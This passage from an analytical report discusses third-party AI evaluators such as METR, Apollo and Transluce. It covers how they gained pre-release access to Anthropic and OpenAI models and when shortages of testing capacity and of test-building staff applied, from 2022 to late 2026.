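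The two programs list six organizations in total. None is a university group or a government body, although AISI tests both companies' models separately. Palisade Research and Irregular are on neither list, and Anthropic was only in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is still good evidence that a late entrant could get in. Transluce launched in October 2024, long after METR and Apollo, and offered something different, an examination of the tests themselves.

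More access can also leave evaluators short of staff. According to Reuters, the companies discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Under such a rule, if four developers each wanted six people from METR, it would need 24. METR had 25 technical staff in November 2026, so one person would be left to build new tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of Anthropic's program that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

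### When each shortage applied

The evidence suggests that pre-release testing and test-building were limited by different things at different times. In 2023 and for much of 2024, pre-release testing could have used another capable group, because companies were asking METR for more than it could do. By the end of 2024, METR, Apollo and the British and American institutes had all tested unreleased models. By July 2026, testers were sharing capped connections and sometimes had only days to work. Pre-release testing therefore probably stopped having room for another general tester between late 2024 and mid-2026. The autumn 2026 programs created a few more places, mainly for groups the developers already knew or those offering something unusual.

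There were too few people to build and check tests by July 2024 at the latest, and probably as early as 2022, when Barnes was advertising for contractors. The shortage remained in November 2026. A new group can help if it recruits people who would not otherwise have joined an existing evaluator, but hiring the same few machine learning researchers that METR is trying to recruit would just move the shortage from one employer to another.
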